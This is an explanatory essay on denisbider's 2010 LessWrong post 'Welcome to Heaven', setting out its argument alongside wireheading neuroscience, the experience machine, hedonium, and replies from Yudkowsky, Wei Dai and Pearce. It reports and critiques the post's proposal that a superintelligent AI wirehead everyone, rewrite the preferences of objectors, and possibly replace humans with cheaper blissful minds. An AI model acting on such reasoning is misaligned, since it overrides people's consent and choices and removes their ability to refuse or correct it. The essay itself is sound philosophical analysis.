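# "Welcome to Heaven": denisbider's 2010 argument that a superintelligent AI should put everyone into permanent bliss

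## The post, its argument and the ideas it assumes

The user denisbider published the short post "Welcome to Heaven" on 25 January 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence. In it, denisbider argues that a well-designed superintelligent AI should put everyone into permanent bliss by stimulating their brains directly, and should alter the preferences of anyone who would rather decline. An archive of the site lists the post with 27 points (votes for minus votes against) and 246 comments. A dozen posts from the same three weeks scored higher, but only three drew more comments. Other users also responded with posts.

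denisbider wrote for people who already knew the local vocabulary, and explained none of it. A Friendly AI, or FAI, was LessWrong's term for a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) whose goals are good for humanity. denisbider credits it with enormous power: it can rewire brains at will and keep everyone safe until the universe ends. What remains open is what it should do with that power.

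The answer is for utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they produce but disagree about what the good is. According to hedonistic utilitarianism, the right act produces the most pleasure minus pain. According to preference utilitarianism, the right act best satisfies preferences, including any about things a person will never feel. Total utilitarianism sums well-being over all beings, so adding a happy being makes the world better. denisbider names none of these views, but the recommendations fit most naturally with one that is both hedonistic and total, since the AI is supposed to create as many beings as it can and fill each one with enjoyment.

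"Shut up and multiply" is a LessWrong slogan for trusting expected-value arithmetic over intuition. By that arithmetic, a 50 per cent chance of saving 300 lives is better than a certainty of saving 100, because it saves 150 on average. People who use the slogan hold that discomfort about the gamble should not change the answer, and denisbider treats discomfort about bliss the same way.

### Where wireheading comes from

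In this debate, wireheading means producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly, without the activities that normally cause it. Taylor (2012) notes in *Wireheading* that the name comes from Larry Niven's science fiction. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles, distinguishes an AI that tampers with its own reward from an AI that makes humans feel good while leaving out much of what makes life worth living. denisbider writes about the second kind and disputes that anything worthwhile would be missing.

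The laboratory work behind the idea began by accident, when James Olds, a postdoctoral researcher at McGill University, tried to stimulate a rat's midbrain and missed. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, reprints Olds's account that the rat kept going back to the corner of the box where it had received the current. Olds and Peter Milner then let rats deliver the current themselves, and published the results as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes a three-hour period in which each lever press sent current into the rat's brain, followed by thirty minutes in which the lever did nothing. Olds and Milner compared how much of each period the rats spent pressing. If a rat pressed more with the current on, they inferred that stimulating that spot was rewarding. The first rat pressed about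 once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep.

Four years later Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported that the rate of pressing depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. Rats that got nothing for pressing a pedal settled at about five presses an hour or fewer. One rat with an electrode below the septal region, an area deep in the front of the brain, pressed about 750 times an hour. Rates near 5,000 were common with electrodes in the posterior hypothalamus, and the highest rate, 7,000, came from the midbrain. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to reach the stimulation, taking more painful foot shocks than rats that hadn't eaten for a day would take to reach food.

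Olds printed a 48-hour record of a rat that pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again. This is less grim than the popular version of the story, repeated by AISafety.info, in which rats pressed until they died of hunger or thirst. Some rats seemed to get enough. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had access for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had access all day.

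### Wanting and liking

A rat that presses a lever 5,000 times an hour evidently wants something, but it is harder to establish whether the rat enjoys what it gets. Neuroscientists have since found that wanting and enjoying can occur separately. Berridge and Kringelbach (2015), in *Pleasure systems in the brain*, distinguish wanting, the drive to seek a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. They measure liking in animals by facial reactions. Rats, apes and newborn babies all make recognizable mouth movements when they taste something sweet, and rats gape and shake their heads at something bitter.

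In 1991 Kent Berridge and Elliot Valenstein used this measure on rats with electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a classic site for self-stimulation. With the current on, the rats ate at least four times as much as normal. They showed no more liking for sweet tastes than usual, and if anything they gaped at sugar as though it were bitter. Conversely, rats that have lost about 99 per cent of the relevant dopamine neurons still like sweetness as much as before, although textbooks for years described dopamine as the pleasure chemical.

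The same split between wanting and liking appears in accounts of addiction. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, people want a drug more as addiction develops, while their liking for it may not change.

Berridge and Kringelbach describe physical generators of liking called "hedonic hotspots", each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, where a small injection of an opioid drug can double the liking reactions to sugar. Direct pleasure may therefore be possible, but an engineer who copied Olds's electrodes might build a creature that craves the current without enjoying it. Since denisbider writes throughout of enjoyment, the AI in the post would have to produce liking, and an AI able to rewire brains at will could presumably target the right spot. Berridge and Kringelbach leave open whether any electrode has yet produced liking. In a final publication in 1977,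 Olds also left unanswered whether a common pleasure lay behind all the lever pressing.

### Heath's patients

In the debate that followed the post, a commenter offered as "good news" a story that psychologists had once sent volunteers home with a button wired to their reward centres, and everyone had carried on as usual. The commenter said only one person pressed it more than ten times a day. When another user asked for a reference, the commenter posted a passage about Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University who began putting electrodes into patients' brains in 1950. The passage comes from a popular book by Hooper and Teresi (1986), excerpted online as *The Orgasmic Brain*. They asked Heath whether humans were as compulsive as Olds's rats, and he said no: "People don't self-stimulate constantly -- as long as they're feeling good."

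A few paragraphs earlier in the same excerpt, Heath describes a patient who stimulated his septal region about 1,500 times an hour. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* gives a lower figure for what is evidently the same man, known as patient B-19. It reports that he pressed the button some 1,500 times in one three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds, and protested vigorously when it ended. The commenter's version also includes a quiet week of normal life that is not in the Heath excerpt. The commenter may be misremembering another researcher's patient. HedWeb's *Physical Control of the Mind* mentions a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with a built-in counter for seventeen weeks, but he was a single patient, not a group of volunteers.

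*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) reports a clear counterexample, a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus. At worst, she stimulated herself all day, neglected her hygiene and her family, and wore an ulcer into the fingertip she used on the dial, according to details quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008).

Berridge and Kringelbach's review of Heath's reports further undermines the anecdote. They concluded that his patients typically did press avidly, but they doubt that the stimulation gave them pleasure. Most of the claims of pleasure are Heath's descriptions, not the patients' words, and Heath never quotes B-19 as calling the stimulation pleasurable. It made him want sex and more stimulation. Heath was trying to change the man's sexual orientation, a goal that Berridge and Kringelbach call unethical. Moan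 and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, say that the patient reported pleasure and euphoria and that observers saw signs of both. Yet in the abstract of his 1963 paper on two patients, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath concedes that people press at high frequency "for reasons other than to obtain a pleasurable response".

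Berridge and Kringelbach cite a similar result from a 2008 study of depressed patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, close to Heath's sites. The patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. While it was on, one patient announced a plan to visit Cologne Cathedral and went the next day. Another wanted to take up bowling again. Neither reported any pleasure from the stimulation itself.

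The anecdote is poor evidence that humans resist wireheading. It rests on a half-remembered retelling of an interview, the interview itself contradicts it, and the people involved were severely ill. Counting button presses could not have settled the question anyway, because it measures how much people want the stimulation rather than how much they enjoy it. The anecdote also tells us little about the post's scheme, in which the AI supplies bliss continuously and nobody has a button to press.

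### The argument in six premises

denisbider does not number the steps. Laid out in order, they come to this:

1. Exploring and creating are valuable for the enjoyment they bring.
2. A Friendly AI could produce that enjoyment directly, with no exploring or creating.
3. The AI should maximize total enjoyment, and so the number of beings enjoying it.
4. Direct stimulation yields the most enjoyment per unit of resources.
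5. People's reluctance is a "cached emotion", useful only while humans had to master their environment.
6. The AI can change the preferences of anyone who objects.

denisbider concludes that a Friendly AI should use all its resources to wirehead as many beings as possible, for as long as the universe lasts.

Premise 1 is based on the three main kinds of meaning in life that denisbider can think of: exploring complexity that already exists, creating new complexity for oneself and others to explore, and pleasure, with wireheading as its "ultimate form". The post then reduces the first two to pleasure, saying that what people get out of exploring and creating "is an enjoyable mental process that comes with these activities". The post relies heavily on this claim but offers no argument for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, had already rejected it in his writing on the complexity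 of value (the thesis that what humans care about does not reduce to one simple quantity) and on fun theory (an account of what would make a future worth living in).

Premise 2 is a stipulation about technology. Given premise 1, it makes the activities unnecessary, because a person doesn't need to discover anything once an AI can induce the thrill of discovery. The bliss need not be crude, since denisbider allows that it could be "explorative or creative or hedonic enjoyment as we know it", whichever the AI chooses to induce.

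For premise 3, denisbider argues only that if you are a utilitarian and believe in shutting up and multiplying, you must want this. The post doesn't argue for either condition. Its wording also differs slightly from the reconstruction above. In the post, the AI first maximizes the number of beings and then gives each of them ultimate enjoyment. Premise 3 refers explicitly to total enjoyment because maximizing that total would justify both steps.

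denisbider asserts premise 4, a claim about efficiency, and only hints at a reason later in the post, remarking that an environment for people to play in would consume resources that could keep more creatures in bliss. The AI would stimulate what denisbider calls "the brain-equivalent", so the beings need not be human or have bodies. Premises 3 and 4 lead roughly to what later writers call hedonium, matter arranged purely to produce pleasure.

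The post gives a sustained argument only for premise 5. On LessWrong, a "cached" response is one that a person stores and repeats without checking whether it still applies. denisbider reasons that humans have always had to explore and create, or else suffer for failing to master their surroundings. Someone who sank into pleasure was in danger, so it was sensible to be wary of pleasure. A Friendly AI would master the surroundings for everyone, which would remove the danger that justified the wariness. denisbider uses this account of where the attitude comes from to explain away the recoil that most readers feel at the conclusion. The account gives no positive reason to want bliss, so premises 1 to 4 have to supply one.

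The post next addresses the same recoil by comparing the outcome to heaven. denisbider can "hardly tell this apart from the concept of a Christian Heaven", a place "where Christians very much want to get". The comparison makes no theological claim, and the six premises don't depend on it, but it describes the outcome in terms that many people already find attractive. If millions hope for an eternity of perfect happiness in which nothing remains to be done, then horror at the idea is not universal, and a reader who feels it may be reacting to the electrodes rather than to the bliss. The comparison also supplies the post's title and last line.

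Christians want to go to heaven, but the post also addresses people who do not want permanent bliss, telling them "that's tough luck". It says they need not feel bad for long, because the AI "can simply modify your preferences so you want an eternally blissful state". This is premise 6, which denisbider states as a fact about what the AI can do. To justify the AI doing it, the post offers only its earlier point about scarce resources. Kaj Sotala, another LessWrong user, wrote a reply post about the objectors' preferences.

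## Is enjoyment all that makes exploring and creating valuable?

denisbider's claim that people get nothing out of exploring and creating except enjoyment could mean two things. It could be about psychology: people pursue discovery only because of how it feels. Or it could be about value: discovery is worth having only because of how it feels, whatever people's motives happen to be. The post's wording suggests the claim about psychology, but its conclusion needs the claim about value. Most of the replies attack the psychological claim, which is much easier to refute.

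### Complexity of value

Yudkowsky had already rejected something close to denisbider's offer in his 2007 essay *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*. The futurist Greg Stock had told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and said he would never take them. He accepts premise 2, that technology could supply the enjoyment directly, but refuses the pills because he rejects premise 1.

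He argues that a hedonist has to show that happiness is the only result of people's choices that matters to them. It isn't enough that happiness accompanies most of what they choose, or even that it is the most important result. A blogger who takes an ibuprofen for a headache halfway through a post values the relief, but may have taken the pill mainly to finish the post. Similarly, a scientist can value both the thrill of a discovery and the discovery itself. denisbider observes that exploring and creating are enjoyable, which falls well short of showing that enjoyment is all that matters to the people who do them.

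This exposes a gap in the argument but doesn't prove that people value anything besides happiness. To argue that they do, Yudkowsky relies on the pill, which provides all the joy of discovery without the discovery. He finds that he doesn't want it. He adds that if happiness were our only reason for acting, it would be hard to explain how we care about other people except as a source of warm feelings. That point works against someone who thinks we are all selfish, but not against denisbider, who wants bliss for as many beings as possible.

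Yudkowsky also concedes that he would place no value on a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures nobody ever saw. Everything he values involves people and their experiences somewhere, and he thinks a discovery has its full value only if it is genuine and somebody takes joy in it. On this view, bliss without discovery could still be worth something, though less than bliss with it.

His later essay "Value is Fragile" (2009) takes a harder line. There he imagines a mind that goes around feeling it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover and helped a friend, without having done any of it. He also imagines a mind with no sense of boredom that replays one optimized experience until the end of time. He considers both futures nearly worthless. That is a big step from "less than full value", and it matters for denisbider's arithmetic. If fake discovery is worth even a tenth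 of the real thing, an AI that can produce it a thousand times more cheaply should still produce it. (Wei Dai, another LessWrong user, made a related point, that complex values may still favour a simple outcome.)

Both essays rest on the general thesis that human values have no short specification. Arbital's *Complexity of value* illustrates it with the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake. The list includes pleasure and happiness, but also truth, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, achievement, adventure and many others. A hedonist will say that the rest are means to happiness. Arbital responds by considering what a happiness maximizer would do as it became more powerful. A weak one might well promote freedom, since people with a little more freedom tend to be a little happier. A powerful one would have no further use for freedom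 and would instead produce a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Many people aren't content to lose freedom at that point, as they should be if they valued it purely as a means.

denisbider describes almost the same outcome and welcomes it. Frankena's list is good evidence about what people value, so it counts heavily against the psychological reading of premise 1. It has less force against someone who thinks that people are wrong about what is valuable. Arbital concedes that nobody can establish the thesis definitively without first settling some questions about what makes anything right.

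### Challenge, novelty and striving

About a year before denisbider's post, Yudkowsky summarized his fun theory in *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for imagining a future that people would want to live in. denisbider uses heaven to make bliss look attractive, whereas Yudkowsky warns that a heaven without work sounds wonderful to a tired peasant but may not be much fun two months later. He wants a future in which people face challenges, have new experiences, do things by their own strength, plan their own lives, and take actions that have lasting consequences.

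Some of this advice is no argument against wireheading. Yudkowsky recommends novelty partly because people get bored without it, but an AI that can rewire brains can switch boredom off. The laws about consequences and self-direction are harder for denisbider to answer, because they concern what happens in a life as well as how it feels. Yudkowsky says people should not be the "sculpted material" of more powerful gods, and that phrase fairly describes what people would become in denisbider's heaven.

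His essay "High Challenge" makes the point with video games. If players cared only about winning, the perfect game would be a screen that said "YOU WIN" forever. According to the notes of LessWrong's *Rationality Reading Group*, the moral is that people can value an experience, the result, and the difficult process of getting there. A commenter quoted in the discussion of *High Challenge* replied that modern games are already close to that screen, since a new player starts out immortal, with fists the size of boulders, and wins. The commenter has a point, because many people enjoy a challenge rigged in their favour.

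A commenter on denisbider's post objected that "the means are an end", because much of what people value is the striving itself. denisbider could reply that the AI can induce the feeling of striving as easily as the feeling of success. The disagreement is then, as before, about whether someone who feels as if they are striving, but isn't, has what they wanted.

Another LessWrong thread, *natural wireheadings formal request*, contains a thought experiment that separates novelty from truth. You are alone in the universe and always will be. After centuries of work you complete your theory of everything, and you are ecstatic. Button A repeatedly resets your mind to thirty seconds ago, so that you relive the ecstasy over and over for five minutes. Button B shows you mildly amusing videos. If you'd rather not press A, you must object to the repetition or to the resetting of your mind, since your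 joy comes from a real discovery and you aren't neglecting anyone.

### The experience machine

The philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the best-known test of whether people want more than good experiences. God and the Good Life's *The Experience Machine* presents it as a test of Jeremy Bentham's view that pleasure is the only good. Nozick asks whether you would let neuropsychologists attach your brain to a machine that can produce any experience you choose. You could feel that you were writing a great novel without writing a word. Nozick expected people to refuse, and concluded that we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, as well as to have those experiences.

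Nozick's experience machine offers a simulated life, with novels and friends in it, while wireheading offers only pleasure. People who want varied and interesting experiences, real or not, therefore have a reason to refuse wireheading that doesn't apply to the machine. One commenter in a later LessWrong debate would have entered a simulator with "only negligible misgivings", provided it left memories intact and allowed contact with other real people, but found pure bliss more repellent. Anyone who refuses the machine because it is fake has at least as much reason to refuse wireheading. denisbider's AI could induce "explorative" or "creative" enjoyment, which brings its offer somewhat closer to the machine's, but the post describes no simulated world to explore.

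Refusing the machine might also be a case of status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever one already has. To test this, De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine learning that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and to choose whether to leave it. When leaving meant being in a maximum security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. In other versions, people split roughly evenly.

Weijers (2014) gave paper questionnaires to undergraduates, about 80 each time. Only 16 per cent said they would plug in to Nozick's original machine. In other scenarios, a person's most pleasant experiences so far had come from a machine and their least pleasant from reality. About 30 to 55 per cent chose the machine in these scenarios, depending on the version. Some versions asked what would be best for somebody else.

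Given these results, the 84 per cent who refuse Nozick's offer can't safely be counted as people who care about reality, because many of them probably dislike the upheaval. But the surveys don't show that hedonism is true either. In De Brigard's scenario, status quo bias favours the machine, but about half of the people chose to leave when no prison awaited them. Those who stayed may have had reasons other than pleasure, such as attachment to the friends and family they knew. They might also have reasoned that if their present, imperfect life was the simulated one, reality was likely to be worse. People who stayed to avoid prison could still value contact with reality, though not above everything else.

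Neither survey offered permanent bliss at the highest intensity a brain can sustain, so neither measured how many people would accept denisbider's heaven.

### "A Much Better Life?"

In February 2010 the LessWrong user Psychohistorian answered denisbider with "A Much Better Life?", a satirical memo from Gamma, the vice president for hedonic maximization at the Omega Corporation. The company sells a simulator that gives customers the most enjoyable life possible and erases their memory of having entered it. Sales are poor, and Gamma can't understand why. People refuse even free trials. Several say they refuse because they were told they would never want to come back. Gamma proposes to install customers by force and bill their accounts, but ends by worrying that "there's something we're just not getting".

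The joke in Psychohistorian's story is that Gamma treats every refusal as a mistake about how pleasant the simulator is, although the customers already know. They are judging the offer by what they care about now, and some of them care about actually accomplishing something. The story makes this position easy to understand, but it is weak evidence because the author decides what the customers do. One commenter pointed out that people give up nothing when they make statements about imaginary machines. Another predicted that many would use a real one despite social disapproval, as they had with video games. The reversed surveys lend this some support. Some of Gamma's customers would presumably have chosen to stay in the simulator if they had woken up inside it.

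### Reasons or only intuitions?

In "Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone" (2011), Luke Muehlhauser tried to strengthen the case that people value more than pleasure. He first offers people a machine that would give them "beyond-orgasmic" pleasure for an abnormally long life. Scientists would then fire it into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody could interfere. He reports that most people say no. His machine is much closer to denisbider's proposal than Nozick's is. Since people can misread their own desires, Muehlhauser then turns to the neuroscience of wanting and liking, the separable processes of seeking something and enjoying it.

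Muehlhauser's most striking example is a study of rats deprived of salt for the first time. The rats had only ever found intensely salty solutions unpleasant, but as soon as they were short of salt, their brains showed signs of wanting it. He concludes that people desire more than pleasure, and that programming an AI to maximize pleasure would not make it friendly.

The user Hul-Gil replied that none of this shows pleasure isn't our objective. If a drug makes someone crave what they don't enjoy, perhaps it has fooled their brain. A smoker who hates smoking and can't stop wants cigarettes without liking them, but nobody concludes that cigarettes are valuable in themselves. Muehlhauser's second step therefore refutes the psychological claim but not the claim about value. It may even help the hedonist, because if people can want things that aren't worth having, their desire for real discoveries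 is weaker evidence that real discoveries matter.

Later in 2011 the user muflax pressed this point in "Why No Wireheading?". muflax had collected every argument against wireheading that turned up in a search, and found that most either assumed their conclusion or relied on intuitions that muflax didn't share. Other people's talk of "valuing" something reminded muflax of people who claim to feel the presence of the Holy Ghost. muflax asked how anyone could tell that they valued a real discovery and weren't just predicting that it would feel rewarding. If something muflax pursued brought no reward, muflax would conclude that the prediction had been wrong. muflax was asking for a reason to reject wireheading, not endorsing it.

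The best reply came from a commenter who imagined an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it can edit its own beliefs so that it expects an astronomical number of paperclips. It will predict that the edit produces no paperclips, so it won't make the edit. A mind can therefore coherently care about the world rather than about its picture of the world. muflax accepted that such minds were possible but doubted that humans were among them, because human brains learn from reward and a simple reward-driven machine would edit itself. The commenter answered that humans can tell the world apart from their picture of it, and that people's reports about what they want must be at least some evidence of what they want.

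Another commenter asked why everyone who can't justify their other goals must default to maximizing reward. The objection seems right, since muflax's question applies equally to pleasure. A hedonist asked why pleasure is good will also eventually answer that it just is.

### The "cached emotions" claim

In premise 5, denisbider tries to dismiss the contrary intuitions all at once by claiming that the recoil from bliss is left over from more dangerous times.

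Learning where an attitude came from doesn't always discredit it. If a hypnotist made someone afraid of a bridge, they should discount the fear, because they would have it whether or not the bridge was safe. If they became afraid after seeing cracks in the bridge, they should keep the fear until somebody repairs the cracks. denisbider's explanation is like the second case, because it implies that wariness of pleasure was a response to a real danger, which the AI will remove.

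A superintelligence that keeps everyone safe is a good answer to people who fear the danger, such as the commenter on "A Much Better Life?" who worried that enemies or political opponents might shut the simulation down. But Muehlhauser's version of the machine already rules out interference, and he reports that most people still refuse it. denisbider can reply that the old emotion has outlived its purpose, but would then have to show that nothing else supports the refusal. Yudkowsky refuses for a different reason, which is that he wants to make real discoveries, and the post contains no argument against it.

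Evolution can also explain why pleasure attracts us. Animals that enjoyed food and sex left more descendants, so humans would find pleasure attractive whether or not it was the only thing of value. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote, "Happiness is just a carrot." If an evolutionary origin is enough to discredit the aversion to bliss, it discredits the attraction too. Another commenter, responding to Psychohistorian, accepted much the same history as denisbider but drew the opposite lesson, arguing that people who would have wireheaded themselves mostly failed to reproduce, which is why those alive today care about other things.

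QRI's *Wireheading Done Right* gives a different debunking explanation, that hedonism may have low status because rejecting it signals intellectual sophistication. This may be true of some philosophers. But accepting wireheading could also send such a signal on a site where users admired each other for following arithmetic to unpleasant conclusions.

The hedonist's best reply is that the case for pleasure doesn't depend on an evolved opinion. Evolution may explain why sugar tastes good, but sugar does taste good, and a person who is enjoying something knows directly that the experience is worth having. Nobody knows the value of truth or achievement in that way. A hedonist can add, as one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay did, that people may be coherent in refusing the pill but still wrong, because their lives would go better if they took it. The same commenter suggested asking whether we would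 still want our other supposed goods if they made nobody happy, and thought we usually wouldn't.

That last test can't settle the matter, because Yudkowsky also thinks a discovery needs someone to enjoy it, so he would often give the same answer. A more informative test is to keep the joy and take away the discovery, and people disagree about that case. The appeal to direct acquaintance is stronger, and it gives a reason to count pleasure as good that doesn't depend on how pleasure evolved. But it doesn't show that only pleasure is good. To show that, the hedonist needs a separate argument against each of the other items on Frankena's list, and denisbider offers only the story about cached emotions.

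## Should an AI spend all resources on producing bliss?

An AI could accept denisbider's claim that enjoyment is the only thing worth having and still leave most of the universe alone. To conclude that the AI should use everything it can reach to produce bliss, denisbider also needs premise 3, that the AI should maximize total enjoyment, and premise 4, that direct stimulation yields the most enjoyment per unit of resources.

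### The resource arithmetic

The post contains no figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose an AI has 1,000,000 units of resources. A varied life, with work, friends and surprises, uses 1,000 units and produces 50 units of enjoyment. A blissful mind uses 10 and produces 100. The AI could use all its resources to support either 1,000 varied lives, with 50,000 units of enjoyment in total, or 100,000 blissful minds, with 10,000,000 units, which is 200 times as much.

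Most of that advantage comes from how few resources a blissful mind needs. It enjoys itself only twice as much as a person with a varied life, but the AI can support a hundred times as many blissful minds with the same resources. Changing the figures therefore doesn't help the critic much. The two options tie only if a blissful mind needs 2,000 units, twice as many as a varied life. Even if bliss were worth a tenth as much, its total value would be 1,000,000, compared with 50,000 for varied lives.

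Changing how the AI adds up enjoyment matters much more. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by enjoyment per being, so 100,000 blissful minds score 100, and so does a single blissful mind, which uses 10 units and leaves 999,990 unused. An average utilitarian still prefers bliss to varied lives, which score 50, and might wirehead everyone alive, but has no reason to use up the universe making more blissful minds.

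The original total also assumes that the hundred-thousandth copy of an experience adds as much as the first. Suppose n identical experiences count as 1 + ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Then 100,000 copies count as about 12.5, and the bliss is worth about 1,251 units. The varied lives all differ, so they are still worth 50,000, about forty times as much. A hedonist can answer this fairly easily, though. If the AI uses the same resources to make sixty different kinds of bliss, with about 1,667 minds enjoying each, the total is just over 50,000. denisbider already allows for explorative and creative enjoyment as well as hedonic enjoyment.

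Copies may count for as much as the original. In a LessWrong exchange about wireheading, one commenter objected that a description of permanent happiness would compress very well, like a description of a gas, whereas meaningful lives have structure. The reply was that preferring states that don't compress is about as arbitrary as wanting paperclips. A hedonist can add that each copy, if it is a separate experience, feels as good as the first.

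### From wireheaded humans to hedonium

The post describes what the AI will do for "us", but premise 4 gives humans no priority. The example can be extended to a wireheaded human, who feels the same 100 units of enjoyment but needs 500 units of resources to support a body and a large brain. The budget supports 2,000 such people, who enjoy 200,000 units between them. That is four times what the varied lives yield, but a fiftieth of what the minds needing the fewest resources yield. An AI following premises 3 and 4 would therefore wirehead humans only until it could use their resources more efficiently. Those premises don't rule out replacing humans, though whether the AI may do so is a further question.

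An AI that spent all resources on producing bliss would turn them into hedonium. EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), has an entry called *Hedonium* that defines it as the arrangement of the universe's resources that best produces pleasurable experience. The entry credits the word to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman, but the idea is older, and LessWrong users were writing about "orgasmium" in January 2010. Alignment Forum's *Hedonium* describes orgasmium as a uniform substance with limited consciousness and constant, supreme bliss. Some people welcomed the prospect, while others used it as a counterexample to the theory that all values reduce to happiness.

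"Utilitronium" is usually broader, meaning matter that yields the most utility, whatever utility turns out to be. For an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, utilitronium is paperclips. For complex values, according to the Alignment Forum, no uniform matter would be best. The user PeerInfinity created LessWrong's entry on utilitronium in June 2010, with a note that the word was hard to find on Google. A "utilitronium shockwave" converts all matter into utilitronium as fast as possible, spreading outwards at close to the speed of light.

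In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) considers computers that could emulate animal nervous systems using far less energy than animals do, and asks whether hedonium would need as much energy to produce pleasure as its opposite, "dolorium", would need to produce pain. Simon Knutsson objects that this leaves out the resources needed to make the hardware and software, which may be lower for pain. denisbider's version of premise 4 has the same gap, because the post calls direct stimulation the most "energy efficient" source of enjoyment without counting the resources an AI would need to build whatever it stimulates.

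Efficiency also doesn't clearly favour the most intense pleasure. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, supposes that each extra degree of pleasure takes more resources than the last. Robots that maximized total pleasure would then produce many mediocre experiences. In the invented example, if a mildly happy mind uses 4 units of resources and yields 60 units of enjoyment, the available resources support 250,000 such minds and 15,000,000 units of enjoyment, 50% more than bliss would yield. Trammell adds that with limited time, the robots would push each planet closer to the maximum, because spreading further brings diminishing returns. denisbider wants both the greatest number of beings and "ultimate enjoyment" for each, but the AI might have to choose between them.

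One hedonist effective altruist expects the opposite, that the enjoyment a mind can feel grows faster than the computing power it uses. If so, the best future would contain vast, interconnected minds having rich experiences. That sounds more attractive than many tiny minds repeating a basic pleasure, but it is no better for humans, because our brains did not evolve to maximize pleasure per unit of resources and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if they did so.

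### Pearce's gradients of bliss

The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. He is closely associated with the phrase "utilitronium shockwave" but prefers a future in which people never feel bad, though they still feel better at some times than at others. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) asks why these "gradients of intelligent bliss" appeal to at least some people while utilitronium appeals to almost no one. One reason is that if an AI turned your matter into utilitronium, the resulting bliss intuitively wouldn't be yours. If it only raised your usual level of happiness, you would keep most of your values, memories and preferences.

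This explains why gradients are attractive, but they almost certainly contain less pleasure, since people would sometimes be below their peak. A total hedonist also has no reason to care whose pleasure it is. Pearce recognizes the difficulty, writing that utilitarian ethics has "seemingly apocalyptic implications" that scholars have hardly explored.

Pearce opposed crude wireheading long before denisbider's post. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (1999, revised 2026), Pearce warns against confusing it with the project of abolishing suffering. In an earlier version, *Wirehead Hedonism*, Pearce says that the image of Olds's rat embodies "a morally catastrophic misconception" of the options, because people recoil from the rat and reject lifelong well-being along with it. Pearce offers readers a future that doesn't provoke this reaction, instead of asking them to get over it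 as denisbider does.

### Complex values and simple futures

Critics on LessWrong usually answered proposals like denisbider's by arguing that people care about many things besides pleasure, so an AI that shared their values wouldn't fill the universe with bliss. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, published on 30 January 2010, five days after denisbider's post, Wei Dai accepted that values are complex but denied that they must lead to a complex future.

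Wei Dai imagines an alien that has all the values of a typical human but also wants, orders of magnitude more than anything else, to fill the universe with orgasmium. As long as it can't do this, the alien behaves much like a human. If it passes its values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe ends up rather simple, even though the alien's values are as complex as any human's.

Humans may be like the alien in that many of our desires are easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, and the few that aren't would shape most of the future. Suppose, in the invented example, that 100 varied lives fully satisfy someone's wish for friendship, beauty and achievement to exist, but that they would always welcome more pleasure. Those lives take up 10 per cent of a budget of 1,000,000 but only 0.01 per cent of a budget a thousand times larger, and the rest goes to bliss. A person could therefore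 accept every item on Frankena's list of values and still recommend something close to denisbider's heaven.

Wei Dai didn't claim to know which human values keep growing with resources, and hesitated to publish in case readers used the argument to excuse a "One Great Moral Principle". Dai suggested that if only a few do, people might get almost everything they want from an AI that has just those values. People could perhaps write those few in by hand, which would avoid the difficulty and danger of having an AI extract all the others.

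Much of the thread was a digression about whether objective moral facts exist. On the original question, one commenter argued that an orgasmium universe wouldn't be simple, because creating it would require interstellar travel, stellar farming and perhaps the conquest of other civilizations. Someone replied that people value complex minds and societies, which elaborate machinery doesn't provide.

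Another commenter listed human desires that could absorb a whole universe, including safety, descendants, power, exploration and compassion. So the values that scale with resources need not include pleasure. But if several values each grow in proportion to the resources spent on them and simply add together, the AI should spend everything on whichever gives the most value per unit. For example, if exploration gives slightly less value per unit than bliss, the AI should do no exploring.

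That result depends on Wei Dai's stated assumption that values add together. A commenter objected that this already assumes that our values are simple, because some of them concern how the others should fit together. Suppose a future's worth is the share of resources spent on bliss multiplied by the share spent on varied lives. A future with only bliss or only variety is then worth 0, and an even split is worth the most. If human values work like this, a value that scales with resources can't outweigh the others, and the standard answer to denisbider stands. It is hard to tell whether they do, since nobody has ever had to allocate resources on such a large scale.

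In 2011 Wei Dai went further and questioned whether human values are complex, suggesting that much of what looks like a value might be mere behaviour that people would discard on reflection. A commenter asked whether Wei Dai would discard boredom, sympathy, or the desire not to have an outside agent optimize one's life too hard. Wei Dai thought it possible, and suspected that the distaste for an easy future was partly a wish to look like someone who enjoys challenges. The commenter found this worrying. People may end up wanting different universes depending on whether they start by protecting their complex values or by loosening them, so an AI can't simply ask what humans would want on reflection.

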